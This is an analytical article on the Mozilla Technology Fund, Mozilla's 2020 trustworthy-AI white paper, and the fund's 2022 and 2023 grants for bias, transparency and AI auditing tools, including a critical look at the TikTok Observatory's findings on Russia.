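# The Mozilla Technology Fund and Mozilla's strategy for trustworthy AI

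## Mozilla's 2020 plan for trustworthy AI

The Mozilla Technology Fund, a Mozilla Foundation grant programme, gave up to $50,000 each to open source software projects, whose code anyone may inspect, use, change and share under a recognised licence. From 2022 to 2024 it awarded $1,133,390 to 23 teams for work on bias and transparency in AI, auditing tools, and AI and environmental justice. The grants served a wider plan that the foundation had set out in "Creating Trustworthy AI", a white paper it finished in December 2020, ten months before launching the fund.

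The foundation is a non-profit that owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Mark Surman, the foundation's head, later described Mozilla in a statement to the US Senate as both "a non-profit foundation and a tech company". The plan in the white paper belonged mainly to the non-profit side. In 2020 that side published the Internet Health Report, held the annual Mozilla Festival, gave fellowships and awards to technologists, policymakers, researchers and artists, and campaigned for more responsible products. Mozilla grouped these under "movement" activities, and when it released the final paper, it said it spent more than $20 million a year on movement building. At that rate, the technology fund's awards over three years total less than 6 per cent of one year's spending on movement building.

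### How the paper came about

According to Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change*, staff spent 12 months in 2019 talking with experts, reading, and piloting campaigns and projects about AI. (In its December 2020 announcement, Mozilla said the work behind the draft took 18 months.) In the pilots, staff pressed YouTube over recommendations that spread misinformation, asked Facebook to open up its data on political advertising, and published a critical buying guide to smart home gadgets. They also put about $4 million into art projects and fellowships on AI's effects on society, according to Mozilla's *Request for comment*, the May 2020 post that invited outside criticism of version 0.9.

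Mozilla accepted comments until September from digital rights groups in Poland, civil rights activists in the United States, machine learning experts and European policymakers, among others. It credited them with sharpening the definitions of "AI" and "consumer technology" and giving racial justice a more prominent place. Version 1.0 followed on 15 December 2020. Mozilla described it as "more like an action plan" than a traditional piece of research, and most of it does consist of proposals, with examples of earlier attempts at them. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) later reported on progress and revised the next steps.

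### Definition, scope and challenges

Mozilla took the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group that advised the European Union. Mozilla defined it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that takes account of accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Read strictly, "demonstrably" means that outsiders must be able to check whether the AI deserves trust, since a company's own assurance is weak evidence. Mozilla called empty assurances "trust washing".

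The plan covers consumer technology, meaning internet products and services for a wide public, such as social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices and online shops. It also covers the systems that companies use to decide on loans and job applications. The plan excludes government surveillance, facial recognition by police and automated weapons, which Mozilla left to groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International. One reason it gave was that new technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them, though it offered no example. Mozilla acknowledged that many of its cases came from the EU and the United States.

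Mozilla's *Executive Summary* lists seven challenges. A handful of companies have the resources to build AI, which stifles competition. Developers often collect and share people's data invasively. Models and datasets reflect existing bias, and the outcomes fall hardest on marginalised communities. Many companies do not show how their systems work, so nobody can readily hold them to account. They build and release quickly, without questioning the assumptions in their products. The industry exploits the workers whose hidden labour maintains AI, and it exploits the environment by using energy and natural resources. Finally, attackers may exploit AI systems in increasingly sophisticated ways. The announcement lists eight challenges, probably because Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), the web page that presents the document, lists the climate crisis separately.

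### The theory of change

A theory of change starts from a long-term goal and works back to the outcomes its makers think necessary to reach it. Mozilla stated its goal as "In a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings." Its two principles are agency and accountability. Agency means that developers design AI with people's control over their own lives in mind. Accountability means that companies are held responsible when their systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. Mozilla called agency proactive because it applies from the design stage onward, and accountability defensive because some harms and bad actors will get through however well people design AI.

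Under the principles, the plan has four medium-term outcomes. Each has four short-term outcomes that Mozilla proposed to use as signs of progress. The table shortens the wording of Mozilla's *The Path Forward*, which lists all sixteen short-term outcomes. The GDPR, mentioned under 4.2, is the EU's general data protection law.

| Medium-term outcome | Short-term outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1. People who build AI increasingly use trustworthy guidelines and technologies | 1.1 Best practices emerge and change industry norms; 1.2 Employers seek staff with trustworthy AI training; 1.3 Diverse stakeholders help to design AI; 1.4 Investment in trustworthy AI grows |
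| 2. Early adopters increasingly take up trustworthy products | 2.1 Developers get more trustworthy building blocks; 2.2 More products include transparency as a feature; 2.3 Entrepreneurs and investors back alternative business models; 2.4 Artists and journalists help people understand, imagine and critique trustworthy AI |
| 3. Consumers choose trustworthy products, and demand them where none exist | 3.1 Products serve people and markets that industry ignored; 3.2 Consumers choose on the basis of trustworthiness; 3.3 Citizens hold companies accountable; 3.4 More civil society groups promote trustworthy AI |
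| 4. New and existing laws make AI more trustworthy | 4.1 Governments gain the vision and skills to regulate AI; 4.2 Authorities enforce laws like the GDPR more widely; 4.3 Regulators get the data and expertise to scrutinise AI; 4.4 Governments invest in trustworthy AI and create incentives for it |

Mozilla used its own history to argue for working on all four at once. In the early 2000s, regulators restrained Microsoft, which had used Windows to build a monopoly for its browser, Internet Explorer. Open source developers created Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and consumers moved to the new browsers and the applications that ran on them. This is thin evidence about AI, because it is a single case told by one of the winners. It does show that the foundation expected open source developers to be one party among several, and to achieve little if regulators and consumers did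 nothing.

The sixteen outcomes contain no figures or deadlines. Many use words like "more" and "increasingly", so a grant could clearly support an outcome without anyone being able to measure how much it helped. Bias and environmental damage are among the seven challenges, but neither has its own outcome (1.3, on who takes part in design, comes closest to covering bias). The technology fund later paid for work on both problems.

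Although much of the fund's work concerned transparency, the paper does not make it a third principle alongside agency and accountability. The summary's longer list of guiding principles (agency, accountability, privacy, fairness and safety) also omits it. Mozilla valued transparency for what people could do with it. The paper lists it as one of the "key considerations" under agency, beside privacy and human well-being, and as short-term outcome 2.2. It also treats transparency as a condition of accountability, since the fourth challenge above is that secrecy about how systems work makes it harder to hold companies to account.

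### Outcomes that open source tools could serve

A small fund for open source software could most easily contribute to four of the paper's sixteen outcomes, three of them in the part on new technology and products. It could do little about consumer demand or the enforcement of the GDPR.

Outcome 2.1 concerns building blocks, the ready-made parts from which developers assemble AI systems. Mozilla's *Building New Tech and Products* mostly discusses methods that protect privacy and new arrangements for governing data. The leading example of a privacy method is federated learning, which researchers at Google created. Many separate devices each do part of the training on the data they already hold, and the system combines their results and repeats the process. The raw data therefore never goes into a central store, as it ordinarily would. PySyft, an open source library, lets any developer use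 the method. Mozilla also recommended differential privacy, which it described loosely as anonymising data before training. Differential privacy is more exactly a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result, and engineers usually meet it by adding random noise.

Data governance is the question of who holds data and on whose behalf. Mozilla compared four answers:

- An information fiduciary is a platform with a legal duty to handle its users' data in their interest. Mozilla saw promise here but also divided loyalty, since the platform would still answer to shareholders.
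- A data trust is an independent body that stores people's data and negotiates with companies on terms the trust has set. It owes loyalty only to its members, and could enforce their data rights collectively. Mozilla's example was UK Biobank, which manages genetic data from half a million people.
- A data cooperative pools data under the democratic control of its members, much as a credit union pools savings.
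- A data commons opens a shared pool to everyone. Mozilla's own Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, had more than 250,000 contributors and 4,200 hours in 40 languages.

A passage under 2.1 is directly relevant to later work on bias. Most small companies build on datasets and pre-trained models from firms like Google and IBM, so a flaw in one of these spreads into many products, and scrutinising the most popular ones would quickly improve a great deal of consumer technology. Mozilla recommended this scrutiny, though it recognised that critics who certified the dominant firms' materials might further legitimise those firms' power.

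Outcome 2.2 asks for transparency as a feature of products. Here Mozilla relied on Jenna Burrell, a scholar who in 2016 separated three sources of opacity in AI. A company may keep its system secret on purpose. People may lack the technical literacy to understand it. Or the system may be opaque because of how machine learning works, and at what scale, so that even an expert with full access struggles to follow it. The distinction matters because each source calls for a different remedy. Computer scientists work on the third, with methods that make a model's behaviour easier to explain, or by having human experts train, tune and correct it. No such method touches the first. Against deliberate secrecy, Mozilla concluded, companies have to build products in a way that lets third parties validate and audit them. (An AI audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour, here usually by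 people outside the company that runs it.)

The chapter's main example is the archive of political advertisements. Under pressure from campaigners and policymakers, Facebook, Twitter and Google had opened libraries that show who paid for an advertisement, how the buyer targeted it and how many people saw it. Mozilla wanted these archives to provide data in bulk, because discrimination often shows only in the aggregate. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job cannot know that the platform showed it to men, but researchers with the whole archive can compare who saw each advertisement. Mozilla also wanted platforms to go beyond advertising, and in some cases to disclose what content they had removed and why. It placed less value on explanations inside a product, such as Netflix's labels linking a recommendation to something the viewer has watched. These may help a user understand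 and act, but they may not help anyone detect discrimination or harm.

Mozilla also wrote that no single kind of transparency will make every AI system accountable, and that some algorithms need less of it than others. Citing work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, it warned that indiscriminate disclosure can obscure a system further by overwhelming people with information. It added that useful transparency is sometimes impossible, and that in those cases "we may need to reconsider whether AI should be used at all" in areas such as health or credit. This goes further than most arguments for auditing, which assume the system will be used and address only how to monitor it.

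Outcome 2.4 covers the work of artists and journalists. Mozilla pointed out that many of AI's faults sit inside systems that are hard to audit, and that journalists often do the job of exposing them. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, published a series in 2016 on bias in algorithms that courts and police used to predict crime, and also showed that advertisers could discriminate through Facebook's targeting. The Markup, which launched in 2020, was devoted entirely to such data-driven investigation. These reporters were in effect auditing AI systems, and they needed tools. Artists could do related work. *ImageNet Roulette*, by Trevor Paglen and Crawford, exposed the biases in image datasets that developers use to train machines to categorise people. Others designed alternatives, as in the workshop "Designing a Feminist Alexa". Mozilla admitted that few of these experiments had yet reached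 real products.

Outcome 4.3 is that regulators have the data and expertise they need to scrutinise AI. Facebook's political advertising archive shows why both matter. Mozilla counted the archive as progress in 2020, but a year earlier it had criticised the interface meant to let researchers' programs query it. Gizmodo quoted Mozilla's complaint that the interface "doesn't provide necessary data", and reported that the European Commission had also called for technical improvements. A company can therefore disclose some data and still leave a regulator unable to investigate. Tools that gather evidence without the company's cooperation are one way round this, though Mozilla stopped short of promising in the paper to pay for them.

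### What Mozilla undertook to do itself

Mozilla said repeatedly that no single organisation could carry out the whole plan. Its own "first step" would be to "invest significantly" in new approaches to data governance, by connecting and funding people around the world who were building working prototypes of data trusts and cooperatives. It would also continue Common Voice and DeepSpeech, its open source speech recognition software. Mozilla believed that new models of data governance could change the next 25 years as much as open source had changed the last 25, by putting users and small developers on a more equal footing with the largest companies. It had chosen this focus before it had the consultation's results. In its May request for comment, Mozilla already treated data stewardship as settled, along with support for African entrepreneurs, researchers and activists, and by December the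 foundation was developing a Data Futures Lab with partner foundations.

The other commitments mostly extended existing work. Mozilla would keep publishing *Privacy Not Included*, its consumer guide to connected products, and organising people to press companies for specific changes. It was already supporting ethics teaching for computer science students at 17 American universities and was looking for partners in Europe and Africa. Its policy work would encourage large platforms to open their data to researchers and governments, and it would use fellowships and awards to bring more people into the field. Mozilla described showing what trustworthy AI products look like in practice as "the most important spot" where it could pitch in, and gave this task to a new set of product innovation programmes.

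These spending plans do not include auditing tools. The paper treated audits mainly as something companies should make possible, and left open who would pay outsiders to do them. The emphasis began to shift in 2021, when Mozilla made AI transparency one of its priorities for the year. It planned to work out what meaningful transparency looks like for builders, policymakers and consumers, and to publish examples of transparency improving people's lives.

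## The fund's launch and its first grants, 2021 to 2022

Mozilla funded open source software well before it had a plan for AI. Between 2015 and 2020, the Mozilla Open Source Support awards (MOSS) gave more than $7.8 million to over 140 projects, an average of roughly $55,000 each. The Mozilla Corporation supplied the money and broad strategy, and the foundation contributed its experience of grantmaking and mentoring (Jayasuriya, 2024, *What is the Mozilla Technology Fund?*). Mehan Jayasuriya was the senior programme officer who ran the new fund, and wrote Mozilla's 2024 account of its results. Many software funders pay mainly for new features, but MOSS also tried to keep existing projects and their teams going, an aim the technology fund inherited.

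In November 2020 the Mozilla Foundation commissioned Simply Secure, an outside organisation, to evaluate its fellowships and awards, and paused most of the programmes in the meantime, according to the foundation's *Reflecting on the Past, Building for the Future*. The evaluation covers 2016 to mid-2020. Simply Secure reviewed internal documents, gathered 84 responses to three surveys, and held 47 interviews with fellows, awardees, staff, funders and others. Two writers, Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin, did further interviews and described the programmes' effects. Mozilla published the results on 4 October 2021, three days before it launched the fund. The evaluators were not entirely independent, because Mozilla chose them and supplied the documents, and Rankin was leading work on one of Mozilla's internal targets by 2022.

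Byrd and Rankin (2021) calculated in *Investment Impact Evaluation* that the share of fellowship and award funding supporting work that advanced the AI goal rose from 35 per cent in 2019 to 63 per cent ($4,482,477) in 2020, excluding projects tied to sponsorship. This count is generous because it includes work mainly about other subjects. When each programme was counted under a single main issue, trustworthy AI accounted for only 21 per cent of investment in 2020, though that calculation excludes MOSS.

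The evaluators were less satisfied with how the foundation decided what to fund. It was unclear how the theory of change and the design of the programmes informed each other, and the evaluators thought this had limited the programmes' impact. They advised Mozilla to start from the change it wanted, with questions like "What things will change as a result of this work?", before asking who wanted funding. They also wanted a standard final report for all awards. MOSS offered a model, since its staff already asked teams what infrastructure and maintenance the money had paid for and which security holes they had fixed.

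### How the fund worked

The Mozilla Foundation's launch announcement, *Mozilla Technology Fund will provide $300,000 to people and projects* (2021), called for projects that would help watchdogs scrutinise influential AI systems and the companies behind them. Mozilla credited MOSS and the evaluation with shaping the programme.

Mozilla chose a theme for each year based on its strategy and theory of change. It looked for an underfunded area of open source where its fellows, staff and partners could give useful advice. The theme for 2022 was bias and transparency in AI. Jayasuriya writes in *2022 Funding Theme* that Mozilla chose it partly to draw on the network of experts it had built through earlier grants and fellowships. The foundation's existing contacts therefore influenced the choice, although the evaluators had advised it to reason from the intended change.

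Jayasuriya's *Our Theory of Change* (2024) lists the selection rules. Every project had to use a free or open-source licence, as defined by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative. Applicants generally needed a working prototype and an established core team, and Mozilla preferred projects that already had users and contributors. For a funder with $50,000 to give, requiring a prototype lowers the risk of paying for software that never runs. Mozilla seems to have applied this requirement flexibly, since it later described its first grants as including "risky bets" on new projects, and one team reported building its application from scratch.

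The call for proposals said teams could also use the money for maintenance, including writing documentation, fixing security problems and reducing technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make old code hard to change. The cohort met online every month for 12 months, with at least one meeting in person if possible, and could consult Mozilla's fellows and staff. Mozilla set looser milestones than it had under MOSS, whose terms were more like a contract. The Mozilla Foundation lists four people on the selection committee for 2022: two of its own researchers, an artist who had held an earlier Mozilla award, and Deb Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who was also a Mozilla fellow.

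### A target for press mentions

The Mozilla Foundation's public wiki listed six objectives for 2022, each with "key results" for judging success. The fund appears under the third objective, "Mitigating AI bias". The target for key result 3.2 was a 25 per cent increase in press mentions of the open source bias mitigation projects that Mozilla had supported.

Press mentions are easy to count, and press coverage was part of how some of these projects worked. A team that exposes a platform's conduct needs journalists to report its findings, because it has no other power over the company. A rise in mentions would therefore be some evidence that outsiders were applying pressure.

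Press mentions would be a poor measure of progress on bias. A developer might use a testing library to correct a voice recognition system without any press coverage, while one report on a dramatic subject could meet the target for the whole group. The entry gives no starting figure, and if the projects started with few mentions, a quarter more would be a handful of articles. News events also affect the count, as journalists had reasons to write about TikTok in 2022 that were unrelated to Mozilla. Jayasuriya's later account of the cohort's press coverage, *Qualitative Measures* (2024), names *The Washington Post*, *The Financial Times* and the Dutch newspaper *NRC* but gives no total to compare with the target.

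The foundation knew it lacked better measures. More than a year after publishing the short-term outcomes in its theory of change, it planned to work out how to establish "initial indicators" for them, as part of its objective on organisational effectiveness.

### The five projects of 2022

The Mozilla Foundation announced five projects in early 2022. Neither the announcement nor Jayasuriya's account assigns them to the white paper's numbered outcomes, so the table's last column is an interpretation based on what each tool does.

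| Project | Team and location | Purpose | Closest outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algowritten | Naromass, UK | Find bias in written text, beginning with sexism | 2.1 building blocks; 2.4 art and journalism |
| Fair EVA | Wiebke Toussaint, South Africa | Test for bias in software that identifies speakers by voice | 2.1 building blocks |
| MAKHNO | Hermes Center, OONI and Tracking Exposed, Italy and elsewhere | Monitor what social media platforms remove | 3.3 citizens hold companies accountable; 4.3 data for regulators |
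| TheirTok | Tomo Kihara, Japan and Netherlands | Show what TikTok recommends to different people | 2.4 art and journalism; 2.1 building blocks |
| TikTok Observatory | Tracking Exposed, Netherlands | Detect what TikTok hides or promotes | 3.3 citizens hold companies accountable; 4.3 data for regulators |

Fair EVA was closest to the white paper's idea of a building block. Its library and dataset let developers check whether a speaker verification model, which confirms a person's identity from their voice, works equally well for everyone. The team used the grant to pay contributors, who revised the code, wrote documentation and launched a database of the technology's vendors and users. Algowritten offered a similar test for writing, in which a user could submit a text and receive an analysis of how it might be sexist. The team used the method on fiction generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's language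 model.

TheirTok began as TheirTube, which showed how YouTube's recommendations differed between invented users with particular interests. Kihara's team adapted the idea for TikTok and built a tool that collected data from real, logged-in users. Other artists and a doctoral researcher adopted the tool. MAKHNO focused on moderation. People would enter material they thought a platform might remove, and the software would monitor whether it disappeared.

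None of the five projects fits outcome 2.2, transparency as a feature of products, very well, because they obtained information that companies had not built their products to provide. Only Algowritten and Fair EVA dealt directly with bias, although Mozilla's 2022 objectives listed the fund under bias.

### The TikTok Observatory and Russia

Mozilla's largest claims of impact are for the TikTok Observatory. Tracking Exposed, a European non-profit later renamed AI Forensics, had been investigating recommendation algorithms since 2016. It first wanted to study shadow-banning on TikTok, in which the platform stops showing a user's videos to others without telling that user. TikTok offered researchers no API, an interface through which programs can request data, so the team had to collect its evidence from outside the platform.

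Its software opened TikTok in automated browsers that imitated ordinary users. It connected through Russian private networks and residential internet addresses to get the content TikTok showed people in Russia, and saved whatever TikTok's servers returned. It also sent the same requests from other countries for comparison. Researchers call this a sock-puppet audit because it records a platform's real responses to fake users.

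Mozilla's award came on 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 4 March Russia made "fake news" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and on 6 March TikTok announced that it was suspending livestreaming and new uploads in Russia. Tracking Exposed was comparing what Russians and Ukrainians could see when its searches from Russian addresses began to fail. In *TikTok content restriction in Russia*, published on 15 March, Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022) reported that the searches failed because accounts from outside Russia, including those of the BBC, the United Nations and TikTok itself, now showed Russian users an empty page. TikTok's servers still returned each account's details, but without the videos, so the team concluded that the company had imposed the block itself.

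The report's best-known figure is that 95 per cent of the content previously available in Russia had gone. Russians made up about 5 per cent of TikTok's global audience, so the team estimated that the other 95 per cent of content came from abroad, which assumes that users in every country post about equally. The figure also describes TikTok's catalogue, not what Russians watched. In *TikTok created an alternate universe just for Russia*, a *Washington Post* story reprinted by Lead Pakistan, a Russian user said their feed stayed lively through most of March, with new posts from popular Russian creators. The block on foreign accounts is well established, but the 95 per cent figure is a rough estimate that Mozilla later repeated as a finding.

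Meanwhile, some users could still upload new videos despite the suspension, until TikTok enforced it properly on about 25 March. In April the team published a second report, which it summarised in Tracking Exposed's *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia*. Before the suspension, 58 per cent of the war-related videos in its sample were pro-war and 42 per cent were anti-war. Afterwards, 93.5 per cent were pro-war and 6.5 per cent were anti-war.

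For this sample, the team chose 12 common hashtags, six from each side, and accessed about 1,000 of the most viewed videos under each (Romano, Kerby and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of TikTok Policies on Information Flows During Times of War*; the *Post*). Hashtags are convenient to sample but can misrepresent opinion in a country that has just criminalised dissent. The researchers acknowledged that opponents of the war had good reason to avoid labels that the police could search, so the drop does not show that TikTok was removing anti-war videos. Marc Faddoul, the team's co-director, later recalled in the Mozilla Foundation's *One Year of Holding TikTok Accountable* that most content before the suspension had opposed the war, but the figures contradict this.

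Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* (2022) reports that by August the team had found TikTok recommending videos that the company had said were unavailable in Russia. When a test account in Russia opened the profile of Sputnik, a state news service, no new videos appeared. After the account followed Sputnik, a video from May appeared in its For You feed, the stream of recommendations through which most people use TikTok. The team got the same result with the BBC and a Ukrainian football club. It called this "shadow-promotion", which is a strong term for showing people videos from accounts they had just chosen to follow. Some verified state accounts were not restricted at all. Salvatore Romano, the head of research, told Euronews, in *TikTok is still promoting banned Russian content to users, says report* (2022), that his team had found six or seven such accounts and did not understand why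 they were exempt.

### The senators' letter

On 17 June 2022, six U.S. senators wrote to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. Cyprus Mail's *U.S. senators press TikTok on whether it allows Russian pro-war propaganda* (2022) reported that all six were Republicans. They cited Tracking Exposed for the 93 per cent figure, along with stories from *The Washington Post*, VICE and TechCrunch. They asked whether TikTok would remove Russian state media, what it had done about the pro-war videos uploaded in March, and whether the Russian government had asked it to suppress anti-war content.

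This is solid evidence that the research reached lawmakers, but Mozilla later overstated it. Jayasuriya (2024), in *Impact Story*, quotes the team as saying that the senators were "summoning" Chew, when they had sent him written questions. Jayasuriya adds that the work was "cited as evidence" when Congress called Chew to testify. Chew did appear before Congress, but in March 2023 and before a House committee. That hearing was about data privacy and harm to children, according to a staff memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on TikTok* (2023). Mozilla may have confused the letter with the hearing.

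### Whether the grant changed TikTok's behaviour

Jayasuriya writes that TikTok changed its behaviour "as a result of" the investigations, and credits a small team and $50,000 from Mozilla. The team made a stronger claim: "Our reports forced the platform to fix its policy!"

The best argument for this is how TikTok came to disclose its block on foreign accounts. Its March announcement did not mention the block, and neither did its April and May updates. TikTok admitted the block to VICE for *TikTok’s Censorship in Russia Is Giving Putin Exactly What He Wants*, which covered the team's March report, and again to the *Post* in April. It first disclosed the block in a publication of its own on 30 June, in the *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022). Russian users had noticed the missing videos within minutes, so the team was not alone in discovering them, but it provided documentation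 that journalists could put to the company. Faddoul's view that this led to the admission fits the dates.

The case is weaker for the uploads. TikTok closed the gap about ten days after the March report had described it, but a VICE journalist had already revealed on 11 March that influencers were receiving money and instructions to get round the suspension. TikTok also had its own reason to act, since it was failing to carry out a policy it had announced. Its spokesperson told the *Post* that it had made no changes to its Russian service since 6 March but was still working on enforcement. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok content restrictions in Russia* attributed changes at TikTok to scrutiny "from us and others", a more modest claim than Mozilla made later.

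The pro-war videos that the team had studied were still online on 20 April, and the foreign block was still in force at the end of June. Enforcing the suspension arguably made things worse for Russian viewers, because it left them with an archive in which most war-related videos supported the war.

Only three weeks separated the $50,000 award from the March report. Tracking Exposed had been developing its tools and methods since 2016, and its other funders included the European Commission and Reset.tech. It did not use its software for analysing the For You feed in the March report, although analysing that feed had been the Observatory's original purpose. However, Mozilla was the Observatory's first funder, and the team came across the block during monitoring that Mozilla helped to pay for. The grant probably helped to put the researchers in a position to notice the block, and their work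 helped to get an admission from TikTok. The evidence does not show that the grant changed how TikTok treated its Russian users.

### What the first year produced

Mozilla awarded $233,390 to the five teams, out of the $300,000 it had announced. The remaining $66,610 would have paid for another full award.

*Overall MTF Impact Statistics* (Jayasuriya, 2024) gives self-reported results from five teams. Four teams, or 80 per cent, reported each of the following: more users, more contributors, greater sustainability, new infrastructure and maintenance work. The figures do not show how large any increase was, so a project with one new contributor counts the same as a project with fifty. Two teams, or 40 per cent, reported more inbound dependencies (other software relying on theirs), which is the most demanding of these measures because another developer must decide to use the project.

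In *2022 Impact Summary* (2024), Jayasuriya calls the cohort a success. The teams' statements in Jayasuriya's *Project Impact* (2024) are often more informative than the percentages. One team reorganised its code and added systematic tests. Another paid its senior developer in advance for six months of maintenance and security work. A third exhibited in a public library and reported that teenagers there became more critical of their TikTok feeds. These results are modest but believable for awards of this size, and a count of press mentions would have missed most of them.

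Mozilla also admitted that it "did not see a huge downstream impact" from the cohort. Other open source projects used some of the software, especially the tools for collecting data from TikTok, but there was no sign of the wide adoption that outcome 2.1 would require. Mozilla was dissatisfied, too, that the vast majority of applicants came from North America and Western Europe. It suspected that its choice of theme had put people off in places where AI was a less pressing subject in 2021.

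## Fellows, research and the grants of 2023 and 2024

Mozilla used fellowships to support people developing ideas and the technology fund to support teams building and maintaining software. In 2022 it appointed its first group of senior fellows in trustworthy AI, for up to two years each. Their subjects included racial bias in dating apps and legal frameworks for AI transparency. In the technology fund's 2024 call for proposals, Mozilla ruled out policy and research projects unless the applicants were building software to support them.

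Two fellows influenced what the fund paid for. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* lists Deb Raji, the computer scientist who had helped select the 2022 projects, as principal investigator of Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT), a study of the tools AI auditors have and the ones they lack. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, audited AI training datasets. Mozilla's *An Expanding Ecosystem* describes how she compared LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, two datasets used to train large generative models, and found hateful content. Surman and colleagues quote her conclusion that "as datasets scale, hateful content also scales". She and her collaborators also tested the software that Twitter, Apple and Google used to crop photos, and found that it consistently favoured white people over Black people.

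Mozilla credits Birhane's work with the closure of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset with racist and misogynist content. But MIT withdrew it in 2020, two years before her senior fellowship began, so the fellowship cannot have funded that work.

When Mozilla (2022) announced auditing tools as the fund's second theme that September, Jayasuriya said the staff had worked closely with Raji and Birhane to identify these tools as a fast-changing and underfunded area. Mozilla defined an audit tool broadly, as any resource that supports the analysis and inspection of algorithms. The definition included benchmarks, crowdsourcing tools and documentation templates, whether outsiders used them or a company used them on its own systems.

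OAT had begun searching for tools only a month before the call, and its main paper didn't come out until 2024, so the fund relied on the fellows' judgement rather than finished research. The paper can be used to check that judgement in hindsight, although Raji and Birhane are two of its five authors and both list Mozilla as an affiliation.

### What auditors had and what they lacked

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations for the OAT study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They took their first 148 tools from academic studies, news articles, government reports, court files and existing lists, and sorted them into categories. They then searched Google and the code-sharing site GitHub to fill the thinner categories, until they found no new kinds of tool. The interviewees worked for technology companies, universities,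 newsrooms, charities and government agencies. The researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America and five in Europe. They also searched for tools in English, so the results mainly describe Western practice.

The paper divides auditing into seven stages. The counts below come from its text and add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. Its summary table gives slightly higher counts for most stages.

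| Stage | What the tools do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Set out principles, checklists and documentation | 184 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy or fairness, or explain a model | 116 |
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Advocacy | Organise action after an audit | 13 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Give auditors controlled access to a company's data or models | 12 |
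| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider public | 2 |

Auditors could choose among many ways to score a model but had little help finding harms or getting companies to fix them. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports and no tools for cleaning audit data, although one government auditor said understanding the data was 90 per cent of the job.

Lack of access to data was among the most frequent complaints. Companies had built three quarters of the transparency infrastructure, and they could restrict it or charge more for it. Outside auditors often wrote their own scrapers, programs that collect data from web pages, but one journalist said these "break all the time". Auditors also ran legal risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. More open source software would do little to reduce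 these risks. The same journalist thought an exemption from the US computer fraud law would help more than access granted by platforms.

Mozilla also drew on its grantmaking and research in its policy work. In comments to a US government agency in 2023, it warned that audits could become box-ticking exercises. It wanted the law to allow audits without companies' consent, but did not want governments to leave accountability entirely to public interest researchers.

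### The eight projects of 2023

Jayasuriya (2024) reports in *What's Ahead* that each of the eight teams received $50,000. The table groups the teams by audit task, using the descriptions Mozilla (2023) published when it announced the awards.

| Audit task | Project and team | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording harms | AI Risk Checklists, Responsible AI Collaborative, US | Turn records of past incidents into open lists of risks |
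| Collecting evidence | AI Forensics, Tracking Exposed, France | Make existing tools for studying TikTok and YouTube easier for others to use |
| Collecting evidence | CrossOver, Check First, Finland | Record what platforms recommend to simulated users |
| Collecting evidence | Countering Tenant Screening, Wonyoung So, US | Gather the reports that landlords use to reject tenants |
| Collecting evidence | Gigbox, Workers' Algorithm Observatory, US | Pool workers' data to study platforms like Uber and DoorDash |
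| Evaluating models | Evaluation Harness, Big Science, US | Test language models, with new human-judged data on summaries in several languages |
| Evaluating models | Zeno, Carnegie Mellon University, US | Let people explore a model's behaviour through code or a visual interface |
| Documenting systems | Reward Reports, GEESE, US | Compare a system's behaviour over time with its designers' expectations |

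Half the awards went to projects that collect evidence about companies from the outside, a priority the OAT interviews support. Evaluation Harness, Zeno and Reward Reports belong to the two stages that already had the most tools. No project was mainly about communicating the results of audits, the stage with the fewest tools.

AI Risk Checklists drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that Sean McGregor started with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the database is meant to make AI safer, as accident reporting has done for flying. Another model for the database was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a shared list of known security flaws in software.

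Anyone may submit a report to the database, and most reports are news articles. Human editors decide whether a report describes an incident. Under their guide, an event counts as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming people, damaging property or hurting the environment, or came close to doing so. The editors group all reports of the same event, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. An entry does not prove that AI caused the harm, because an allegation is enough for inclusion.

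The software stores entries as documents that don't all need the same fields, so editors can add new types of incident and ways of classifying them. By early 2022 the database held reports by 1,199 authors from 547 publications, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). It had a scheme for classifying kinds of harm but still lacked a rigorous technical one. A later scheme covers a system's goals, methods and failures, and lets annotators separate what they know from what they think likely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 188 incidents classified this way.

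The checklists were meant to help auditors use these records. An auditor first lists the possible risks of a system, then estimates how probable and how serious each one is. Auditing firms kept their own lists confidential, and the Responsible AI Collaborative planned an open alternative based on the database's code and data. Such a list would have the same gaps as the database, including any harm that nobody has reported. Ojewale and colleagues observe that incident databases mostly record harms after they happen, often from second-hand reports, and may not explore the causes.

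*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) places the database among the best-known and most comprehensive public collections of AI incidents, alongside one run by the OECD. But the database existed before Mozilla's award, and its standing in 2026 does not show that auditors use the checklists.

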